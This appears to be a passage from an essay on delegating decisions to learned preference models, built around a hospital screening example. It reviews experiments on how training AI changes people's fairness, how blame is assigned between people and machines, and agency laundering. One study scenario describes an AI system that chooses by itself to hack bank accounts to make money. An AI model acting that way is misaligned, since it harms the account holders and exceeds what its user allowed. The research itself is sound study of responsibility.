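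Self-interest explains part of the change, because a possible swap gives dictators a financial reason to care about the receiver's share. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that self-interest alone would have raised the estimated weight on the other player's money by 0.1, but it rose by 0.16 when the dictator was ahead and by 0.29 when the dictator was behind. They suggest that not knowing which position they would end up in made people think more broadly, much as the philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society.

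To test whether the future players mattered, the researchers ran a group of dictators who risked a swap within their own pair and had no effect on anyone later. Although these dictators had more of their own money at risk, they chose the selfish option 63.9% of the time, compared with 58.7% in the group whose choices affected future players. But most of the differences between the two groups were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

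If these results carry over to hospitals, reminding the head that real patients will bear the consequences may have little effect. The head might answer differently if they expected the programme to read their own scans.

### People who pay to teach fairness

Other experiments found that people behave more fairly when they train an AI, even though it costs them money. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Participants played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI and half with another person. Some participants knew that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session. In every round, a picture of a webcam and a note that the offer was "used to train AI"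 reminded them of this.

In the first experiment, 110 people trained the AI and 103 did not. The trainers rejected more offers of $1 to $3, which the researchers counted as unfair. They may have done this to get better offers in the later session. The second experiment therefore added 107 people who trained the AI knowing that only other participants would face it. They too rejected more unfair offers than people who did not train an AI, and about as many as people who trained one for themselves.

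Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report the same behaviour across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. They also brought participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI earlier still rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers take as a sign that the new behaviour had become a habit.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to proposals. Some of them would make proposals to that AI themselves in a later session. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible should have accepted low offers, both to get the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. People rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that they relied on intuition rather than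 reasoning about what the AI would learn, but someone who had thought it through and cared more about fairness than money would have done the same.

A member of the team raises a similar doubt in WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, without any thought for the consequences. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because people who weren't training an AI saw the same offers and rejected fewer of them. Knowing about the training must have strengthened the tendency. The webcam image may have contributed by making people feel watched.

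### Why the results differ

The two teams' findings could both be true despite their apparent conflict, because the teams compared different things. Treiman and colleagues compared people who trained an AI with people who didn't. All of Klockmann and colleagues' dictators trained an algorithm, and the groups differed in how much influence each dictator had. Training an AI could make people fairer, and sharing the training with others could weaken that effect.

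One result from the dictator games fits this reading. The sole trainers put a positive weight on the other player's money even when that player already had more than they did, which Klockmann and colleagues describe as unusual. Training the algorithm may have made them more generous, but the experiment had no group of dictators who trained nothing to compare them with. Where the two teams' designs overlap, neither found that people who trained a model for their own future games treated others significantly differently from people who trained one for strangers.

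Participants also had different things to gain or lose in each task. In the ultimatum game, an unfair offer shortchanges the responder. Rejecting it punishes the proposer as well as teaching the AI, so resentment and a sense of fairness both favor rejection. In the dictator game, the dictator gains from unfairness and has to give money to someone else to teach the algorithm to be fair. In the die-roll task, the extra money came from the researchers, so cheating had no obvious victim.

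Rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game cost participants very little. They received 5% of what they had earned in one round, drawn at random from the 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or about 0.6 cents on average. Players in the pivotality experiment went home with about €14. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher, and they don't know whether their participants would have given up larger sums.

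The responders also did not know how the AI would use their answers. It might have learned to make fair offers, or to keep as much money as it could. Rejecting a low offer makes sense as a lesson in either case, since an AI that tries to keep the most money also has to learn which offers people will refuse. The dictators, by contrast, knew that their algorithm would try to choose as they had.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some ultimatum game players that their answers make up only 1% of the training data. If their extra rejections of unfair offers disappeared, pivotality would probably explain the difference. If the extra rejections continued, the game or the stakes would be a more likely explanation.

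The head of screening is most like the dictators who trained an algorithm alone and let it decide for strangers. Those dictators were about as generous as the ones who decided for themselves, which is mildly reassuring. But they knew exactly what the algorithm would do with their choices. A head who thinks the comparison questions are a practice exercise may not feel responsible, even though nobody else is training the model.

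### The preferences that the model learns

These experiments matter for fidelity because a model can learn only from the behaviour people show it. In the die-roll studies, about 95% of people reported honestly when they did it themselves, but only about half chose honest training data. A model that learned from people's own reports would have been honest on behalf of nearly all of them, while one that learned from the examples they picked would have cheated for about half. Either could be said to represent the person, the first by copying how they act and the second by doing what they want done for them when they don't have to do it themselves. If an analyst offers the head a choice between "your past decisions" and "a training set of your choice", the two options may produce very different weights.

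Averaging many people's answers reduces random error, because individual errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove a shift that everyone shares. Suppose the programme replaces the head with 100 clinicians, each determining 1% of the weights. The average would represent the profession better than one person's view does. But if every clinician also becomes slightly more willing to spare their own clinic extra work, because their answer hardly counts, the average will include that shift in full. Klockmann and colleagues call this a dilemma, because more democratic training may produce a more selfish algorithm.

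The people who train the model may not notice. At the end of the pivotality experiment, dictators rated how well the algorithm's choice matched their true preferences, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. A programme that asked its 100 clinicians whether they were happy with the model might therefore find nothing unusual in their answers.

Retesting can fail too. If training a model changes how people behave, and the change lasts as it did in the ultimatum game, the later answers an analyst uses to check the model will contain the same shift as the answers that trained it. The model would pass, but its predictions might still differ from the decisions the person made before anyone mentioned training.

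That difference is sometimes appropriate. Treiman and colleagues treat it as a problem for algorithms that aim to learn unbiased preferences, and it is one if the aim is to predict what someone will do when no model is learning from them. But the head of screening has to set a policy that patients can ask them to defend. A head who thinks harder about missed cancers because the answers will become policy is doing the job properly, and those answers are a better basis for the weights than the head's usual habits. The shift that comes from shared responsibility is harder to justify, because a clinician could hardly tell a patient that they gave less weight to missed cancers because 99 colleagues were also answering.

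Plausible deniability is a different problem, because the model may represent the person accurately. If the head picks a training set because it comes from a clinic that calls few patients back, the model will do what the head wanted. The head can then truthfully deny to the patient ever having asked for a higher threshold, and the training set will not show why the head picked it.

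## How blame moves between person and model

Whether a denial like that would satisfy the patient depends on how people assign blame when someone acts through a machine. The die-roll studies measured what delegators do, while other experiments ask people to judge a delegator afterwards. Using a machine reduces the blame on the person in some of these later judgments and increases it in others.

### Rewards and penalties for delegating

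Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 people at a German university solve ten visual logic puzzles in five minutes. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For 76 participants the delegate was another participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to do as well as the people in the room. A computer drew one of the ten answers at random, and if it was right, a third person earned extra money. Before learning what had happened, the third person could raise or cut the participant's pay by up to €4, setting separate amounts for success and failure, with and without delegation.

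| Outcome | Possible delegate | Average reward if the participant used their own answers | Average reward if the participant delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Person | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| Success | Algorithm | €2.38 | €2.70 |
| Failure | Person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Failure | Algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |

On average, people gave money even after a failure, so the punishment was a smaller reward. After a failure, participants who had relied on the algorithm got about 45 cents more than those who had relied on themselves, a statistically significant difference. Relying on another person made no significant difference after a failure, and neither kind of delegation made a significant difference after a success.

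Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to a person. But they compared each kind of delegation only with doing the task oneself. Estimated from the reported p-values, the benefit of having delegated when the task failed was about 35 cents larger with the algorithm than with a person, with a 95% interval from roughly −20 to 90 cents. Delegating to the algorithm also earned participants about 32 cents more when the task succeeded, so people may have slightly approved of using the algorithm regardless of the outcome.

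The participants did not seem to expect any leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, which is not a significant difference. Those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate to either.

*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, also with money at stake. In a modified trust game, borrowers were less likely to repay a lender who had delegated the lending decision, and the drop was larger if the lender had used an algorithm instead of a person. Lenders were still more willing to delegate to an algorithm. The borrowers explained that the lender had not seemed to put in much effort or be very involved. That would be hard to say of Feier and colleagues' participants, who had all solved the puzzles before choosing whose answers would count. If effort explains the difference, a patient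 might judge the head of screening more harshly after learning that the weights came from twenty quick comparisons.

The outcome may matter more than who or what made the decision. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, a failure cost participants about €1.30 to €1.50, roughly three times what they gained by using the algorithm. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, found a similar outcome bias in investment decisions. One participant handed a risky choice to an agent, who could decide alone or use an algorithm, and then rewarded or penalised the agent, either before or after learning how the investment had turned out. The result strongly influenced the reward or penalty, whether the agent or the algorithm had made the choice. The patient with the missed tumour is also judging by a bad result, although a programme with reasonable weights will regularly produce such results.

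### Blame within a team

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine a bank's loan-processing team made up of one human and either an AI system or a second human. In the scenario, an internal investigation found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but didn't show which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. Some imagined being the human member, and others judged the team from outside.

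| Study | Participants | Point of view | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Team member | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Observer | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | as above | Observer | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Team member | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4, from outside | 601 in both versions | Observer | 64.1 | 55.1 |
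| 4, from inside | as above | Team member | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Replacing a human colleague with an AI raised the share of responsibility people accepted themselves by 7 to 14 points. This is surprising because people usually try to pass blame on. Participants in the first study still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, but this was less than others put on a human colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less free to decide. In the second study, the human's share rose by 12 points on average, and perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of those points. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to fit their earlier answer. The extent to which people credited the teammate with mental abilities, such as telling right from wrong, did not explain the effect.

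The scale also covered only the employee and the AI, so a participant who thought the bank or the software vendor was at fault could not record it, and every point they withheld from the AI went to the employee. These results suggest that someone who hears only that a radiologist and a diagnostic model missed a tumour together will blame the radiologist more than if two radiologists had missed it. Hearing about the head and the analyst as well could change that.

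### Who chose the harmful step

People judge differently when they know who did what. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user only told it to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In the last, the AI chose both the goal and the method. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not force them to blame the other less.

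| What the user decided | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To make money, and to do it by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Only to make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, and did not fall further when it chose the goal as well. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles. The blame for a person who obeyed an AI's order to hack the accounts was about 87, the same as when the person gave that order. Following orders reduced the AI's blame but not the person's, perhaps because people assume that a human can refuse.

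Participants blamed the user less when the scenario included more parties. In another study, the developer had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants then blamed the user less, even though this version added that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Their judgements of the AI hardly changed. A further study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, this description cut the user's blame from about 50 to 28, although the user's conduct was the same. An account of the missed cancer that lists an elicitation algorithm, a preference model and a diagnostic model might reduce the head's blame in the same way.

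Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases where a human and a machine each acted autonomously and contributed to a harm. Across three studies with 628 people and stories about driving, medicine and the military, participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, almost 5,000 people judged accidents in which a human and an intelligent car shared the driving and both made mistakes. They blamed the human more than the car. Shared control may explain why this differs from Meier and colleagues' result, since a person who can take the wheel seems to be in charge of the car as well as their own driving.

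### Why the results conflict

Feier and colleagues compared delegating a task with doing it alone, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared working with an AI teammate with working with a human one. Both main findings could therefore hold if people receive less blame when they work with an AI than when they work alone, and less still when they work with a colleague. This would require human delegates to reduce blame more than machines do. Feier and colleagues' averages point the other way, but they are too imprecise to rule this out.

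The studies also differ in what the judges knew. In the puzzle experiment, it was clear whose answer was wrong. In the loan scenarios, participants could not tell who had made the mistake, so they had to rely on general ideas about who is in charge. When Carro and Lagnado or Meier and colleagues described a machine that had chosen a harmful step or broken a norm, people were quite willing to blame the machine.

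The puzzle experiment and the trust game both used real money and reached opposite results, so real money alone doesn't explain the conflict. The difference between judging oneself and judging others isn't enough either. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, people took less responsibility themselves than they assigned to an invented employee called Jo, but an AI teammate raised the human's share by a similar amount in both cases, about 10 points in one and 9 in the other. A less studied difference is whether the judge was the victim. The puzzle judges stood to lose money themselves, whereas the people reading about loans had lost nothing. A patient also stands to lose something, and much more than the puzzle judges did.

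### A model trained on the person's own work

None of these experiments used a model of the delegator's own preferences. The dictator games did, but they tested how people behave while training the model, not how others blame them for what it does.

The closest test concerns writing. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) told 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin had produced the post with a standard language model, with one fine-tuned on Robin's past writing, or without any language model. The post was either helpful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

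Robin earned about 14 to 18 points more credit with the personalised model than with the standard one in the UK, the US and Singapore. In China the difference was 5 points and not significant. Several participants explained that the output drew on Robin's own ideas and work. But personalisation hardly affected blame. In the UK, the US and Singapore, blame differed by less than 4 points between the two models. In China, Robin got about 5 points more blame with the personalised model, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for participants' experience with and attitudes to the technology. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for using none, which seems inconsistent with the idea that people are generally blamed less when they use machines.

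Earp and colleagues had predicted that personalisation would not affect blame, because publishing something without checking it is careless whatever produced it. In every version of the story, the user published without checking, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a careful user whose personalised model made a mistake.

A model that writes like Robin also differs from one that decides as Robin would. If the results did carry over from writing to deciding, learning the weights from the head would increase the head's credit for a successful programme without increasing the head's blame for a missed cancer. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest otherwise, because a head whose answers set the weights is more like the user who specified the method. Researchers could test these predictions about blame by describing the same missed cancer to several groups and changing only the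 source of the weights, such as the head's answers, the vendor's default settings or the average of 100 clinicians' answers.

### The person nearest the machine

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. In 2018 an automated Uber car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had also missed her, with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses this case to illustrate what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the responsibility for a failure of the larger system, which protects the system's reputation. Elish observes that if an autopilot has not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognises, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

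At the hospital, the radiologist is an obvious person to blame, because the patient met the radiologist, not the head or the analyst, and the radiologist's name is on the letter that sent the patient home. But the radiologist may have seen only the word "clear", which meant that the estimated risk was below a threshold somebody else had set. The head could be in the same position if the board had ordered the elicitation, the analyst had swapped the weights by mistake, and the head had received only a form to sign.

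People in such positions may not feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Supervisors had seven seconds to pick an available action or reject them all. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash. Those with a single available action felt less responsible than the other groups, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. This group had made better decisions in the earlier emergencies, because the AI always left the correct action available.

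The effect disappeared when supervisors had two actions to choose from; they did not feel significantly less responsible than those with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer a "pseudo-choice" that keeps people feeling responsible without giving them any control. An analyst could do this to the head by presenting the recommended diagnostic model beside one that is obviously worse. The head and everyone else at the meeting might then leave feeling that the head had chosen.

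Some of the blame can also fall on the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. In one case, a scammer cloned a woman's voice from her online videos to fake her kidnapping. The mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

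The AI's share of the blame often went partly to the user or the victim, rather than all to the company that deployed it. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. The calculation is difficult because the remaining shares must add up to 100%, so a juror who scales them all up gives the victim a larger share without thinking any worse of the victim. Even so, a patient who ignored a symptom because their scan had come back clear could be worse off when people who blamed the diagnostic model have to blame somebody else.

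*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the reverse of a moral crumple zone, in which the model absorbs the blame, at least in the explanations people give, and this protects the people and institutions behind it. This can happen without anyone planning it, since the model's output is often the only thing an outsider sees. But someone who knows that people will look at the model first can also exploit that.

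### Five conditions for agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues introduce agency laundering with the example of a fictional department chair who has full control over the curriculum. The chair wants to abolish "phlogiston studies" but does not want to face the anger of the colleagues who teach it. So the chair leaves the decision to a committee and appoints only people who already want the subject gone. When supporters of phlogiston studies complain, the chair replies that the committee made the decision.

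On Rubel and colleagues' definition, someone launders their agency when all of the following are true:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They ensure that something else, such as a process, a machine or another person, helps to cause what happens in that area.
3. They attribute morally relevant qualities to it, such as neutrality or reliability, either openly or by implication.
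4. This obscures how far they themselves caused the outcome.
5. As a result, they fail to account adequately for something they are responsible for.

The chair meets all five conditions. The chair had authority over the curriculum, brought in the committee, and let people think it would weigh the evidence fairly. This hid the chair's role in arranging the result. Colleagues could still ask why there was a committee, but they did not know to ask the chair why phlogiston studies had to go.

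The chair's distinctive wrong is preventing people with a legitimate interest from demanding the real reasons, even if the department was right to abolish the subject. In a variant of the story, a chair who also wants the subject gone appoints a full committee out of a sincere belief in departmental democracy, knowing that most members will vote against the subject. This chair owes colleagues an explanation only for forming the committee, and can give one, so the fifth condition is not met.

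Now suppose the head of screening tells the patient that the algorithm chose the diagnostic model.

Choosing a suitable model is the head's job, so the first condition depends on what the head could have known. Rubel and colleagues count both what a person knew and what they could reasonably have found out. A head who turned down the analyst's offer to explain the elicitation therefore meets the condition, but one the analyst misled about its purpose might not.

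The second condition holds if the head agreed to the elicitation and accepted its result, because the head then ensured that the algorithm helped cause the choice. If the board had imposed the whole procedure, the head would not have ensured this, and the board would be the more likely launderer.

The head meets the third condition without having to praise the algorithm. Using its result for thousands of patients implies that it is reliable, and saying that an algorithm chose suggests that the choice was a technical calculation involving nobody's opinion.

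Learned preferences make a difference to the fourth condition. "The algorithm chose it" leaves out where the weights came from. The algorithm used the head's own answers to find the model that the head would like best, but the patient will probably imagine a computer comparing medical data to find the best model. The chair had to search for committee members who would vote as the chair wanted, whereas an analyst builds a preference model to agree with one person. Presenting the preference model's choice as independent becomes more misleading as the model matches that person more faithfully.

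The fifth condition holds if, as a result, the patient never hears why the head would accept only four false alarms to avoid one missed cancer. If the patient asks how the algorithm works, the analyst may explain it very well, but no explanation of the binary search can justify the weights.

So the head who gives only that reply is laundering their agency, unless they lacked the information that responsibility requires. They could avoid this by adding that the algorithm picked the model that fitted their own view of the two errors, which would tell the patient whose view to question. The head would still owe the patient reasons for that view, and might have none, but would no longer be hiding that reasons are needed.

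The head's two replies resemble the two versions of Carro and Lagnado's story that differed most in how much blame the user received. "The algorithm chose it" makes the head sound like the user who only set a goal, whose blame was about 50. "It followed my answers" makes the head sound like the user who gave exact instructions, whose blame was about 87. Those two users acted differently, whereas the head's two replies describe the same conduct. Nobody has tested whether wording alone would shift blame this much, but the head has an obvious incentive to say the algorithm chose it.

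Averaging other people's answers would change what the head has to explain. If the head had used the answers of 100 clinicians in the belief that the weights should reflect the profession's judgement, the head would resemble the democratic chair and need to explain only the choice of method. If the head had picked 100 clinicians known to dislike follow-ups, the head would resemble the original chair.

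### Teachers' scores in Houston

Rubel and colleagues' example from public administration is the Houston school district, which in 2012 set out to improve teaching by dismissing its least effective teachers. The district identified them with EVAAS, a commercial system that estimates each teacher's contribution to pupils' test results. Over the first three years, 20% to 25% of the teachers the system rated ineffective left under this policy.

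The teachers could not check their scores because the software was a trade secret. The district also would not correct individual mistakes, explaining that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district and could change every other teacher's score. The teachers sued, and Rubel and colleagues report that a federal district court agreed in 2017 that the district had violated their right to due process.

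The district defended EVAAS by saying that it reliably measured pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that this is largely irrelevant even if true, because a pupil's progress differs from a teacher's contribution to it. They cite the American Statistical Association, which noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have little effect on such test scores, and that rankings based on the scores are unstable. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district laundered its agency. It had authority over dismissals, gave the software a part in them, vouched for the software, and drew attention away from its own decision to dismiss people on the basis of the scores. The dismissed teachers were told that they were ineffective, which the scores could not establish.

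The head of screening could make a similar mistake when defending the learned weights. Suppose the head tells the patient that the preference model predicted 95% of the head's answers in a test. That would be a good reply to someone who doubted that the weights were the head's own. But the patient wants to know why the programme tolerated that many missed cancers, and a model can predict the head's answers almost perfectly even if the head's trade-off is indefensible.

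Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with a criminal case in Wisconsin. A judge sentencing Eric Loomis referred to a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program, but also gave reasons of his own, including Loomis's conduct under earlier supervision. The state's supreme court accepted this because the score had not determined the sentence, and it required judges who use such scores to support them with independent factors. Rubel and colleagues think the judge is therefore clearly responsible for the sentence. They add that if he had thought just as carefully but written only that he agreed with the score, he would have laundered his agency. Loomis would then not have heard the reasoning he was entitled to hear.

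### Unintended laundering and responsibility gaps

The department chair set out to deceive, but none of the five conditions mentions intent. Rubel and colleagues say inadvertent laundering appears compatible with their definition, though they leave its moral importance open. A head who sincerely believes that the algorithm worked out the best model from medical data could give the patient the same reply as a cynical head and leave the patient just as misinformed. If the sincere head could easily have learned the truth, all five conditions seem to hold.

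Such a head is less blameworthy than the chair, who knew the truth and hid it. But the patient loses the same thing in either case, so it makes sense to correct the reply without first proving bad faith. Laundering of this kind may also be more common with preference models than with committees, because the head may never have understood that the comparisons were setting a policy, while the chair had to pick the members personally and would almost certainly remember doing so.

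Agency laundering is easy to confuse with a responsibility gap, because both leave the patient without anyone to hold responsible. The difference is that in agency laundering somebody does meet the conditions for responsibility, but others can't see that they do.

Claiming that there is a responsibility gap can itself be a form of agency laundering. Rubel and colleagues adapt one of Matthias's examples, a toy robot that learns to move around a home and injures a child. Suppose the manufacturer never fully tested whether the toy could knock over a toddler, and after the injury it says that the toy's learning process was opaque and nobody could have predicted the accident. That may be true of the particular movement that hurt the child, but it draws attention away from the manufacturer's decision to sell a heavy, unpredictable machine without properly testing that risk.

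The same check applies to the unreadable network that misrepresented the head's preferences. The head can truthfully say that no one could have foreseen that particular error. But if a readable model would have worked nearly as well, that statement would obscure the decision to use a network that nobody could check.

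## When may a model of someone's values decide?

Suppose the head of screening has read the weights, agrees with them, and tells every patient whose view of the two errors they express. No one is laundering agency, and the head can defend the trade-off to anyone who objects. The head may still have been wrong to hand the decision over, because it may be that a person ought to make some decisions even when a model would make them equally well.

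### Owing someone a human decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that doctors and judges can owe a person a human decision even if an AI system would always reach the same conclusion as human experts. The argument rests on the duties their roles give them to a particular patient or defendant. These duties include what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. For Susienka, a life-changing decision shows this respect only if someone bears its moral weight, by endorsing the decision for this person and facing what it will do to their life.

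According to Susienka, an AI system can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. A doctor who only passes on the system's output doesn't do it either. The patient therefore loses something even when the output is correct, whereas a responsibility gap arises only when something has gone wrong.

This argument also applies to a model of the doctor's own values, even though its choices reflect what the doctor cares about, because someone has to take responsibility for each decision separately. If an algorithm had learned a judge's sentencing preferences perfectly, it would give the same sentences as the judge, but the judge would never have considered the defendant.

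The argument has less force against the head of screening, who sets a policy and doesn't decide about any particular patient. On Susienka's view, the doctor who sends the patient home is more likely than the head to owe them a human decision. If the programme uses the threshold to send patients home automatically, a patient can complain that no doctor made the decision, but they would have the same complaint if the head had worked out the threshold by hand.

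Susienka objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, and writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". That claim seems too strong. A doctor's prognosis also relies on what happened to earlier patients, and a patient who learns that their risk is 30% has learned something useful. Susienka's claim that a person deserves attention to their own circumstances is more convincing. A doctor can hear that a patient's mother died of the same cancer after a clear scan, even if the system has no field for it.

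### Consistent models and inconsistent people

A fixed preference model could remove inconsistency from human decisions, because it gives identical cases the same answer. Two patients with the same scan may get different treatment because they saw different doctors, or the same doctor on different days. People in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study were inconsistent in this way. Defenders of automation add that nobody can directly observe a doctor's reasoning either.

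Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject this comparison with an individual mind in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their book on fairness and machine learning. Decisions about jobs, credit and university places usually come from institutions, which have procedures for giving reasons, hearing new evidence and correcting mistakes. Institutions adopted these protections because individual officials are inconsistent and hard to understand. A model that replaces an official's judgement therefore needs the same protections, even if the official was just as hard to understand.

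Consistent decisions can also be arbitrary. Barocas and colleagues use a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between applying a rule haphazardly and having no good reason for the rule. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is consistent but has no good reason for the rule. Likewise, a preference model with the hidden age weight would apply the same higher threshold to all 80-year-olds, but none of them would be given a reason for it.

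Susienka accepts that human decision-makers can be worse than AI. Someone whom the courts have historically treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and Susienka would let them have one. AI may also be the best available option when a human decision would come too late. In such cases, the affected person can waive the right to a human decision, but it doesn't follow that the doctor or judge can waive it for them.

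### Rules, copies and predictions

Barocas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of automation, which differ in where the reasons for a decision come from.

| What the software does | Example in screening | Where to look for the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a rule that people wrote | The hospital decides to call back everyone with a risk above 20%, and a programmer codes the rule | The discussion that produced the rule |
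| Copies past human judgements | A model learns from the head's old decisions whom the head would call back | The head's own thinking, if the head can remember or explain it |
| Predicts an outcome | A model learns from old scans and later diagnoses who has cancer | The choice of outcome to predict |

Turning a written rule into software removes discretion, because someone has to decide in advance which facts will count. Barocas and colleagues describe a system for allocating state-funded carers that included a question about whether the person had any foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because they were an amputee. An official with discretion could have seen that this answer defeated the purpose of the question.

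A model that copies past judgements can leave out the reasons for them. Developers of expert systems, an earlier approach, tried to write down how specialists reasoned, but the specialists couldn't always explain it. Learning algorithms avoid this difficulty because they need only the specialists' decisions. The model can then apply a judgement thousands of times without anyone having said what justifies it, and people may trust the model more than the original judgement because it looks objective.

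The model may also reach the same decisions as the person for different reasons. Barocas and colleagues describe software that grades essays by their vocabulary. It can match teachers' grades fairly well, since better writers tend to use more sophisticated words, but it doesn't check whether an essay makes sense. They conclude that a copied judgement can be too similar to the human one, because it inherits people's prejudices, and also too different from it.

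Metric elicitation starts by copying the head's judgement, but it produces a number that people can discuss. Once the head reads that one missed cancer counts as much as four false alarms, colleagues can dispute the ratio, and the hospital can adopt it as a written rule and give its reasons. With the unreadable network, the hospital could debate whether to copy the head's judgement, but not what that judgement is.

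Predicting an outcome makes one reason explicit, because developers have to name the outcome, but they can still choose the wrong one. Barocas and colleagues cite a healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs to identify who would benefit from extra care. Black patients had cost less than equally ill patients of other races, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. The screening programme combines prediction with copying, using a diagnostic model that predicts cancer and a preference model that copies the head's judgement.

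### Judgement that nobody uses

Susienka also worries that delegating decisions harms the people who delegate them. Judges who have to pass a harsh sentence themselves keep having to ask whether the law is right, and they may stop asking if a model gives them the sentence. Susienka extends this to citizens, following the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy depends on people feeling effective responsibility for their society. People who leave hard decisions to machines may lose both the habit of making them and the belief that their judgement matters.

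Letting a human override the model may not prevent this. Susienka expects overrides to be rare, because people tend to defer to the system and because institutions adopt such systems to save time.

Susienka presents no measurements of this decay. In the closest evidence from the training experiments, Treiman and colleagues' participants kept rejecting unfair offers after they had stopped training an AI. That suggests that working with a model can change how people choose later, but those participants had been practising a judgement, not leaving it to the model. A better test would compare doctors who had relied on a preference model for a year with doctors who hadn't, on cases that both groups judged alone.

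If judgement does decay, this is a particular problem for preference models, because they are checked against the person's own judgement. Suppose the head repeats the elicitation after five years of seeing "0.8" in every report. The new answers might produce 0.8 again because the head still believes in it or because the head has stopped thinking about it, and the result would look equally reassuring either way.

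### Patients who cannot decide

The head of screening, the doctor and the judge could all make the decision themselves, but many patients can't. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to decide when key medical decisions were due. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to decide for them. Unlike the head of screening, these patients have preferences but not the authority to decide.

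Surrogates should first follow any wishes the patient expressed in advance, ideally in an advance directive, a document that people write while they still have capacity. If there isn't one, the usual standard is substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able to, and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. If nobody knows enough about the patient to answer the question, the surrogate should choose what is best for the patient.

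*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old married woman, S, who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the treatment to continue.

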